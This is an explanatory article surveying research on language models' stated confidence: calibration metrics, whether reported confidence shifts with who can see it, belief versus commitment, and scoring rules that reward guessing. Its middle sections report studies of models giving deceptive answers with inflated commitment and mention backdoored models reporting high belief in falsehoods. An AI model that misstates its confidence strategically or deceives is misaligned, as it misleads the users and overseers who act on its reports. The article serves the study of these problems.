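# How audience and visibility change the confidence language models report

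## Stated confidence, and what it means for someone to see it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can report how sure they are of an answer, usually as a percentage. People and software act on that figure. Someone preparing a legal brief may check a citation reported at 60% confidence but accept one at 95%, and a company's software may pass low-confidence questions to a stronger model or an employee. Both practices assume that the figure depends on the question and the answer. It could also depend on cues about who will read it, and a few research groups, most of them since 2025, have begun to test whether it does.

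In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate identical copies of themselves on six policy motions. After the opening speech, each debater gave its chance of winning as a number from 0 to 100, which was kept private in one set of debates and shown to both sides in another. The average was 64.1 in private and 63.5 in public, a difference well within chance. The right figure was 50, since each model faced an equally good debater, so the models overrated their chances by about as much in public as in private.

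What to make of so small a difference depends on how these numbers behave when nobody is varying the audience at all.

### Getting a number out of a model

Stated confidence is the probability or verbal degree of certainty that a model writes in its output. Asking for it is the simplest way to measure a model's confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) ends each multiple-choice question with a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. Other researchers accept a phrase such as "fairly likely".

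A researcher with access to a model's internal probabilities can measure its confidence without asking for it. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. For a longer answer, researchers multiply the probabilities of all its tokens. They often then take the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, because otherwise long answers would score lower just for being long. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that this is the only confidence signal that exists whether or not anyone elicits it. Commercial providers often withhold these probabilities.

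One can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and count how many of the answers agree. But a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tried this on 99 trivia questions with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and on four of them all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors, and the same thing happened on two of them.

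Users see a model's text, including the number it states for its confidence and any hedges or refusals, which also convey doubt. They don't see token probabilities or a tally of samples. Visibility therefore mainly concerns stated confidence, and the other two measures are useful for comparison.

Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked two equivalent questions about it, how likely it was to be right and how likely it was to be wrong. Individual scores changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. An experiment that adds a sentence about an audience also changes the wording, so a shift of a few points on a single answer could come from the rewording alone. Averaging over many questions removes some of this noise, but not any part that shifts every answer in the same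 direction.

### Scoring the number

A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds for every other confidence level. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The table shows scores for three sets of confidence levels it might give for those ten answers.

| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
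|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% on five right answers, 40% on the other five (two right, three wrong) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 99% on the seven right answers, 90% on the three wrong ones | 0.28 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by grouping answers with similar confidence, taking the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that writes 70% on ten answers and gets seven right has an ECE of 0. The ECE is also 0 if the model writes 100% on five answers and gets all of them right, and writes 40% on the other five and gets two right. If it writes 99% on seven right answers and 90% on three wrong ones, and the two confidence levels are grouped separately, the gaps are 0.01 and 0.90, and the ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90, or about 0.28. The result depends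 on the grouping, and putting all answers from 90% to 100% in one group gives 0.26 for the same ten answers.

The Brier score does not require grouping the answers. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then averages the squared difference between that outcome and the stated probability. If a model states 70% for each of ten answers and gets seven right, its score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true belief.

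Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. If every answer has 70% confidence, all the pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. If five of the right answers have 100% and the other five answers have 40%, the right answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in six, so the AUROC is 18/21, or about 0.86. In the trivia experiment of Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement between samples.

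A model that is right 70% of the time and writes 70% on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its numbers don't help a reader who has time to check only three answers choose which ones to check. A model that writes 99% on its correct answers and 90% on its wrong ones is badly overconfident, yet a reader who knew this pattern could catch every error by checking the answers rated below 95%.

Something close to the uniform 70% occurs in practice. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small open models put nearly all their stated confidence on a few high values, with fewer than 5% of responses below one half. They then trained one of these, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based on the Brier score. Its calibration error fell because its average confidence moved closer to its accuracy, but its AUROC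 did not rise, so it was no better at giving lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. When they switched from one set of mathematics problems to a much harder one, its success rate fell by 39.1% and its mean confidence by 9.7%.

The distinction matters for studies of audiences because if being watched led a model to add ten points to every confidence score, its AUROC would not change. Only a measure that uses the size of the scores would show the increase.

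### The baseline in 2026

Developers publish little that would help set a baseline, and the calibration figures come from people outside these companies. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveys the technical reports of major models released after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and finds no calibration metrics in any of them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found the same in a smaller review.

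In ConfidenceBench, 15 models answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions were answerable only by someone who had been there, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each with a Brier score of 0.103 and a calibration error under 0.09. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% every time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had a calibration error of 0.34.

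The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is larger on harder questions. In November 2026, the highest accuracy on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions, was 54.8%. The top ten entries had calibration errors of 20 to 57 points, on a variant of the measure that gives large gaps extra weight. Models tested when the exam came out did worse, with errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. But the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had already failed to answer correctly, and this kind of selection favours questions on which models are confidently wrong.

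How much the task matters is easiest to see by following one model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, appears in four studies:

- Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked models to tell photographs from generated faces. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.1 points. Most of the models they had tested a month earlier were overconfident, by up to 29 points.
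- Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had models match three short texts to the ages and genders of their authors. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 64% confidence and 63% accuracy. With only three texts, this is thin evidence about anything wider.
- Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a folder of financial documents and tools to search it. Even with the irrelevant files removed, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98.5% confidence and 82.9% accuracy. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the true gap is probably smaller.
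- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked the Ultra version to predict which open problems in geometry it could solve. It gave an average of 61.7% and solved nine of 87, or 10.3%. Its AUROC was 0.71, so the ranking was still of some use.

The gap ranges from zero to 51 points. Part of that spread comes from how the studies were designed. The geometry figures are forecasts of future work, and the model had picked problems it judged it had at least an even chance of solving. Choosing problems this way invites overestimates. Models can also be underconfident. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points on Lee's three texts and by about 6 on the portraits, and it was close to calibrated on the financial documents.

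Researchers therefore can't subtract a standard amount of overconfidence from a model's numbers before looking for the effect of an audience. Each experiment needs its own comparison condition, with the same model and the same questions. It also needs to leave room for reported confidence to change. On the financial documents without the irrelevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 90% or more on all 123 of its answers, and an audience can hardly raise the confidence of a model already at 98%. The debaters' confidence could have risen, since it was only in the 60–69% range.

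Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often newer models give a wrong answer when they lack the right one and could have declined. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. The rate gives some indication of a model's caution, but it is no substitute for a stated probability.

### Audience, visibility and stakes

None of these studies varied who would see the model's number. (One of Lee's conditions is labelled "audience-awareness", but that refers to the people the students were writing for.) To vary this properly, an experimenter has to separate three factors. The audience is whoever the model is led to think will read its confidence: an opponent, a user, a grader or nobody. Visibility is whether that audience can see the stated confidence. Stakes are what the model is told it will gain or lose depending on the number it reports. Each row of the table changes one of these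 factors.

| What the prompt tells the model | Audience | Visibility | Stakes | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your opponent will read your speech, but not your confidence | Opponent | Hidden | None | |
| Your opponent will read your speech and your confidence | Opponent | Visible | None | Visibility |
| A user will read your speech and your confidence | User | Visible | None | Audience |
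| A user will read both, and you lose points for being sure and wrong | User | Visible | Points | Stakes |

An audience effect is a change in stated confidence caused by who can see it, with the question, the answer and the stakes held fixed. Moving between any of the first three rows could reveal one. Adding points may well change the stated confidence too, but that would be an effect of the stakes. In practice, audience and stakes tend to change together. A grader normally awards marks, so a prompt that replaces a user with a grader often adds stakes as well. If the stated confidence then changes, nobody can tell which of the two caused it.

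Prasad and Nguyen's comparison comes close to changing only visibility. The debaters had the same opponent in both conditions, and the researchers asked them to think of their estimates as bets in dollars, which hints at stakes. Each debater also had a scratchpad, a marked section of its output for explaining the bet, which the researchers kept private to encourage honesty and discourage bluffing.

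In the private condition, the model was told that its scratchpad and bets were private, but the researchers read the scratchpads and bets from every debate, as they had to in order to publish them. A model cannot check a promise that nobody will look, and its training data include many papers in which somebody looked. If the private and public numbers are the same, the model's reports may not depend on readers, or the model may treat everything it writes as something that will be read. A difference is easier to interpret because the real readers are the same people in both conditions, so it must come from the prompt, either from the audience it described or merely from its wording.

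An ordinary benchmark prompt also doesn't tell the model that its answer will be private. The request in ConfidenceBench doesn't specify a reader, and the model may well write as it would for a user. The 2026 figures therefore describe confidence reported to an unspecified audience, which might differ from what the same model would report if told that nobody would see its answer.

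## Belief, commitment and signal: three things a confidence report can express

When a debating model gives itself a 70% chance of winning, the number could express a belief, meaning its own estimate of how likely it is to win. It could also express commitment, or how firmly the model stands behind its case. Or it could be a signal, chosen to discourage the opponent. The number is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

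Anyone who calls the number a strategic signal, chosen for its effect on the reader and not only for its accuracy, relies on three premises:

1. The model has a belief that is distinct from the number it reports.
2. The number changes with who can see it, while the belief stays the same.
3. The change goes in the direction that serves the model's aim in the task.

The prompt sets the aim, such as winning a debate or being the one a user relies on in a delegation game. The argument doesn't depend on the model wanting anything.

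Suppose a researcher can independently measure a debater's belief, and compares debates where the opponent can't see the debater's reported confidence with debates where the opponent can.

| Belief, hidden → visible | Report, hidden → visible | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 50% | 50% → 70% | All three premises hold |
| 50% → 50% | 70% → 70% | The model inflates its confidence, but not for the opponent; premise 2 fails |
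| 50% → 70% | 50% → 70% | The report follows the belief; premise 2 fails |
| 50% → 50% | 50% → 40% | Premise 3 fails, unless the debater gains from being underrated |

In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, average confidence was almost the same in private and in public. This seems to fit the second row, although nobody measured those models' beliefs by other means. The third row can occur when the audience provides information. If a model is told that a doctor disagrees with its diagnosis, it has a reason to revise its belief, and its report should change too.

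Premise 1 would be doubtful if a model's internals and other behaviour provided no information beyond the reported number. It would also be doubtful if different ways of measuring belief gave incompatible results, because there would then be no single quantity for the report to differ from.

Even if all three premises hold, it doesn't strictly follow that a model's confidence reports depend on their effects. Language models learn from human writing, and people in debates and sales pitches tend to sound sure of themselves. A model that imitates them would report a higher number in front of an opponent, and that number might help it even if the model didn't choose it for that reason. A researcher can distinguish imitation from strategy by changing which reports the rules reward while keeping the setting the same. If the rules reward a debater for appearing weak, a strategic model should lower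 its number, whereas an imitator should keep it high. The distinction matters less if the model adjusts correctly to one unfamiliar set of rules after another. It may still have learned to do this from people, but its reports then depend on their effects, which is enough for the conclusion to hold.

The studies in this section bear mostly on premise 1. None of them varied who would see the number.

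### Rating truth and defensibility separately

A lawyer can defend a claim she thinks is false. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models report a similar split by having them rate each of their answers on two ten-step scales. The first is the probability that the answer is factually correct, which the paper calls belief, or b. The second is how confidently the model could defend the answer if challenged, based on how coherent and persuasive its reasoning is, regardless of whether the answer is true. The paper calls this commitment, or c. Each step stands for a number between 0.05 and 0.95, and the belief-commitment gap is c minus b. Since b, like c, is a rating the model writes in its output, "reported belief" is a safer name for it.

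The main experiment used three open models (Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash) and 734 prompts from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime poses ethical dilemmas with two options. DeceptionBench puts the model in situations with conflicting motives or outside pressure. MASK tests whether it will contradict known facts, for instance by writing a blog post that claims birds are surveillance drones. The models answered under five instructions:

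- **Neutral:** reason step by step to an answer.
- **Persuasive:** give the answer you believe is correct, as confidently and persuasively as possible.
- **Plain falsehood:** give an incorrect answer and state it plainly.
- **Credible falsehood:** give an incorrect answer in a way that appears honest.
- **Inflated falsehood:** do the same, express maximum certainty and report the highest confidence category you can justify.

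Another model, GPT-5-Nano, then read the reasoning and the answer, without the ratings, and flagged responses that tried to mislead someone. These are Qwen's average ratings on MASK:

| Instruction | Flagged as deceptive | Commitment | Reported belief | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.08 |
| Neutral | Yes | 0.46 | 0.25 | +0.21 |
| Persuasive | No | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
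| Persuasive | Yes | 0.61 | 0.39 | +0.22 |
| Plain falsehood | Yes | 0.35 | 0.08 | +0.27 |
| Credible falsehood | Yes | 0.44 | 0.08 | +0.36 |
| Inflated falsehood | Yes | 0.70 | 0.06 | +0.64 |

Across the three falsehood instructions, reported belief stayed near the bottom of the scale while commitment doubled. The step from credible to inflated falsehood raised average commitment for every model on every benchmark, but moved average reported belief by at most 0.035. Part of this difference may be obedience. The inflated-falsehood instruction asks for the highest "confidence" category, and the response form labels the commitment rating "Confidence" and the belief rating "Truth Confidence", so a model that follows the instruction literally would raise its commitment rating.

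The neutral and persuasive rows are more informative because nobody asked the models for a falsehood in those conditions. For Qwen and GLM, deceptive answers had a positive gap in all eight comparisons, from 0.03 to 0.31, and other answers had a gap of zero or below in all eight. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same reversal. GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave too few usable deceptive answers to draw a conclusion. Every model's prompt said that an answer can be highly defensible yet unlikely to be true, which may have encouraged the models to give two different numbers. But the models saw the same wording for deceptive and other answers, so it can't explain why the gap changed sign between them.

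The truth scale fits some prompts badly. In one DeceptionBench scenario, Qwen played a salesperson who wanted customers to believe that counterfeit goods were authentic. It recommended descriptions that suggest luxury without naming a brand, and rated this advice 0.75 for commitment and 0.05 for belief. A sales strategy is neither true nor false, so the low belief rating could reflect either the fact that the product is fake or a judgment that the advice is wrong.

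A low rating under a falsehood instruction could also simply reflect the instruction. To check, Asad and colleagues showed each model its own answer in a new conversation that contained only the question and the answer. Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B still rated their instructed falsehoods on ThoughtCrime at about 0.05. On the other two benchmarks, ratings for instructed falsehoods were between 0.07 and 0.27. Qwen and GLM rated deceptive answers from the neutral condition at 0.16 to 0.56, against 0.77 to 0.81 for the rest. The low ratings therefore mostly persisted without the original instruction.

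For the same fresh conversations, Asad and colleagues also computed the probability that the model gave to the word "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. Qwen's probabilities broadly matched its ratings, but GLM's did not. On deceptive answers that GLM rated between 0.17 and 0.56, its probability of "True" was between 0.57 and 0.89. Asad and colleagues treat the probability as the unreliable measure. They may be right, but the experiment provides no independent evidence of which measure is closer to what GLM believes.

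Training can change a model's commitment rating while barely changing its belief rating. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on about 22,000 dilemmas, with the unethical option as the target answer and no confidence ratings in the examples. Under the neutral instruction, commitment then rose by about 0.10 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, while average reported belief hardly changed.

Commitment is also associated with how persuasive people find a text. Fifteen annotators compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same prompt, one from the original Qwen and one from the fine-tuned version, and chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking. Excluding ties and pairs with equal commitment, they chose the answer with higher commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons (reported as 78%). The answers also differed in wording and content, so the annotators may have been responding to those differences.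 They didn't see the commitment ratings, so the result doesn't show how a visible number would affect readers.

Low reported belief can indicate that an answer is deceptive. Where no instruction asked for a falsehood, it separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of up to 0.89, although for GLM on DeceptionBench the AUROC was only 0.72. Commitment separated them less well, with an AUROC of about 0.73 for Qwen on both benchmarks. For induced deception the AUROC reached 0.99, but that figure pools answers from all the instructions, so it partly measures the difference between models told to lie and models not told to lie. Some models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them answer falsely, report high belief in their false answers, so this signal does not detect them.

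Asad and colleagues state that both measures are self-reports. Reported belief may differ from what the model internally believes, and a model that reports commitment may still change its answer when challenged. For premise 1, the study shows that models can give two different reports about one answer, in a pattern consistent with a speaker defending something it doesn't believe. It doesn't show whether either report reflects an internal state.

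### Whether the number follows the truth or the decision

Users usually ask a model just one question about its confidence, and the reply could mix belief with commitment. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested which of the two the reply follows more closely.

In the first phase of the experiment, the model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate step, with no mention of a later decision. In the second phase, the model saw its answer again and either committed to it, in which case a fictitious user would see it, or abstained and replied "I don't know". Kumaran computed two AUROCs for the same confidence ratings. The first measures how well the ratings separate committed answers from withheld ones, and the second measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The decision–truth gap is the first AUROC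 minus the second. For example, if the ratings scored 0.76 on the decision and 0.60 on correctness, the gap would be +0.16.

The tests covered eight models, four of which wrote out their reasoning first, and benchmarks that ranged from factual questions to expert-level problems. Across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format, the average gap was +0.16 for stated confidence and about zero for confidence based on the probability of the answer token. In the four models that didn't write out their reasoning, token probabilities were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The comparison is less clean in the reasoning models, because their uncertainty is spread over a long text and the probability of the final answer token captures little of it.

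A positive gap proves little by itself. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, its confidence will predict abstaining well, however poorly it tracks the truth. Kumaran therefore took the stated confidence of the non-reasoning models and subtracted the part that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for predicting correctness was 0.49, which is no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to the model's readiness to commit, beyond any estimate of the truth.

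That conclusion is stronger than the data require, because models can be sincerely wrong. Suppose a model overrates an answer for some reason that doesn't show up in the token probabilities. It will report high confidence in that answer and commit to it, so the remainder will predict the model's decision but not whether the answer is correct. This design therefore can't distinguish mistaken belief from commitment. Kumaran grants that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence. To separate mistaken belief from commitment, an experimenter needs cases where the model has some reason to commit to an answer that it rates as false. Asad and colleagues collected deceptive answers that fit this description.

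Kumaran also used probes to study Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google DeepMind. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One probe used activations from just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, and predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. Another, trained to predict whether the answer was right, reached 0.66. The activations fell into two clusters along the direction that the first probe used, and the smaller cluster held 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. The decision whether to stand behind an answer was in effect settled before the model was offered the option to abstain.

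### Whether internal confidence affects behaviour

A belief should affect what a model does. Abstaining is a convenient test of this, since a model that assesses its own answers should withhold the ones it rates poorly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 four-option questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They then repeated the questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

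GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second round. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave its chosen answer in the first round, which they calibrated using other questions. This confidence predicted the abstentions far better than the difficulty of the question did. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers used activation steering on Gemma 3 27B, adding a pattern to the model's activations while it ran. They built the pattern from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence trials. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, 28.2% without steering, and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The effect is large, but the way they built the pattern weakens it as evidence. They sorted the trials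 by the margin between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain. The pattern was therefore partly a pattern for abstaining, so steering with it could be expected to change how often Gemma abstained.

The researchers also had each model rate its confidence in words after the first round. These ratings were worse than token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures correlated only at about 0.3 to 0.4. But in all four models the ratings helped to predict abstaining after the researchers controlled for token probabilities and question difficulty, so the ratings share something with whatever determines whether a model answers.

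### When the model forms its assessment

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model assesses its answer only when asked for its confidence or has already done so by then, mostly using Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. If the assessment begins with the request, any mention of a reader in that request could shape the whole assessment, whereas if the model has already assessed its answer, a later mention of a reader could affect only what it does with that assessment.

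Their prompts contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on a request that comes later. If those activations already carry an assessment of the answer, the model must have formed it unprompted. The researchers intervened at that point in several ways:

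- They steered the activations at the line break towards high or low confidence, and the stated confidence rose or fell. The same intervention one token later did nothing.
- They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a different question on which the model had been unsure. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were the same as before.
- They stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer when it wrote its rating. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. In a shortened prompt, blocking its view of the line break changed about 21%.

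The model seems to assess its answer as it finishes writing it, store the result, and retrieve it when asked for its confidence. The stored assessment is more than a summary of token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers regard retrieving this assessment as the main way the model produces a confidence rating, but not the only one. Most of the results also held in a smaller Qwen model and in Magistral Small, which reasons before answering.

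Because of this timing, premise 2 may depend on where a prompt mentions the audience. An audience described in the opening instructions could alter the stored assessment, and then the belief would not stay fixed. If the audience is described only in the request for a rating, it comes too late to alter that assessment, so a change in the reported number would be easier to attribute to the reporting than to the belief.

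Written reasoning may also come after the assessment. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied models fine-tuned to predict real events from news articles. When they forced one of these models to answer before reasoning, it mostly gave the same forecast and confidence as it did after reasoning. They also removed articles from the prompt. In 23% of the cases where a removal had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning did not change. Experimenters who treat a private scratchpad as a record of what the model believes may therefore miss what influenced its forecast.

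### How far the words and the internal measures diverge

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities, covering 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. The average correlation between the two across individual questions in eight classification tasks was only 0.135. This is partly because many models give nearly the same high number every time, which leaves little variation to correlate with the token probabilities. A model may just have a habit of writing 8 or 10 out of 10, so a low correlation doesn't show that it conceals a different opinion on each question.

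Some of that habit seems to come from training. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests, had an average calibration error of 0.287 in their stated confidence, compared with 0.191 for the base models they came from. Zhang and colleagues ask whether stated confidence is "a separate user-facing behavior", and the comparison gives that idea some support. It also fits the imitation reading better than the strategic one, because a style learned for users in general would raise a model's stated confidence whoever was reading, even in private conditions.

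Researchers using probes often find more information about correctness than the model's stated confidence conveys. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions, of which it got 57% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above chance, while probes on the same model scored between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on where in the network Cacioli placed them. Sarfati and colleagues likewise found that probes on their forecasting model had a much lower calibration error than its stated confidence.

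Cacioli then fine-tuned Gemma to state a confidence that matched how often it got each training question right over ten attempts. The planned version failed because it left out the questions Gemma usually got wrong, and so included no examples of low confidence. A second, exploratory version included them and raised the AUROC to 0.774 on new questions, but accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Gemma's original confidence reports were therefore poor because it did not normally use the information it had.

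In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it states. Each probe picks out a direction in the model's activation space. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so a change along one direction has almost no effect along the other.

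The relation between stated confidence and accuracy also depended on how Miao and Ungar prompted the model. Using averages of activations in place of probes, they found a cosine of up to +0.26 between the two when the model only rated its confidence. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so the activations for high stated confidence pointed away from those for high accuracy. The result comes from a small base model, and larger ones may differ. Still, many studies of confidence, including the one by Asad and colleagues, ask for the answer and the rating together, which could explain some of the gap they find between report and belief.

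### Which of these is the belief?

Premise 1 holds in a weak form in the open models that researchers have examined. Their internal states contain information about whether their answers are right, and some of that information is missing from their stated confidence. Before calling it a belief, we would also want to know that the model uses it.

Probes that track correctness are uncertain evidence here, because researchers train them on an answer key and they can pick up information that has no influence on what the model does. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could read both correctness and confidence from activations at several points in the text where changing those activations had no effect on the rating. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether information about correctness inside Gemma 3 27B helped predict when the model would abstain, after accounting for stated confidence and token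 probabilities. It did not help (AUROC 0.51).

There is better evidence that the model uses the assessment it stores just after its answer, since interventions on it change the rating and it predicts the decision to commit. Beliefs can be inaccurate, so this assessment could be a belief even though it is only weakly related to correctness. But the model also draws on it when writing the rating, so the two are much less distinct than premise 1 requires. The evidence of being a belief is therefore weakest for the internal quantity that differs most from the stated rating.

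Experimenters who want to test premise 2 have to choose one of these measures in advance and check that it stays the same when the audience changes. None of the studies here did this. With closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, outside researchers can't use probes and often can't see token probabilities. They can show the model its answer in a fresh conversation, as Asad and colleagues did, and ask how likely the answer is to be true. The fresh conversation leaves out the opponent or user from the original prompt, but the model still writes its new rating for whoever is asking.

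## When an honest number pays: scoring rules, cheap talk and training

A model that has assessed its confidence in an answer can report that number or a different one. Which is more advantageous depends on how someone scores the reported number and what readers do with it.

### What the Brier score rewards

Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has probability p of being right, and reports r. The Brier penalty is (1 − r)² if the answer is right and r² if it is wrong, so the forecaster expects a penalty of

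p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Multiplying this out gives r² − 2pr + p, which is the same as (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term depends only on the belief, so no report can change it. The first term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting p. With a belief of 60%, the numbers are:

| Report | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
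| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

A false report raises the forecaster's expected penalty by the square of its distance from the belief. Inflating a report by ten percentage points adds only 0.01, while inflating it by forty adds 0.16. Even a small gain from exaggerating slightly can therefore outweigh the penalty.

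Some plausible penalties are not proper. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising a model by the absolute difference between r, the probability it reports for its chosen option, and the outcome, which is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if not. If the model believes the option is 60% likely to be correct, its expected penalty is 0.6(1 − r) + 0.4r, or 0.6 − 0.2r. This falls as r rises, so the model minimises it by reporting 100%. The same is true of any belief above 50%.

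### Grades that reward a guess

Most benchmarks ignore confidence. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never has a lower expected score than saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence, since developers choose and tune models by such scores. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they checked could give any credit for expressing uncertainty.

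Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, leaves p − t. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence exceeds t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip). A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2.

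The updated version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the grading matters with results from two OpenAI models. On 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores about −56 points per hundred questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt said that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% of the questions and slightly overtook o4-mini on accuracy.

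The researchers also stated the scoring rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised every model's average score. Grok 4's rose the most, from 0.02 to 0.22. The models declined more often at higher thresholds, but not nearly often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four averaged below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

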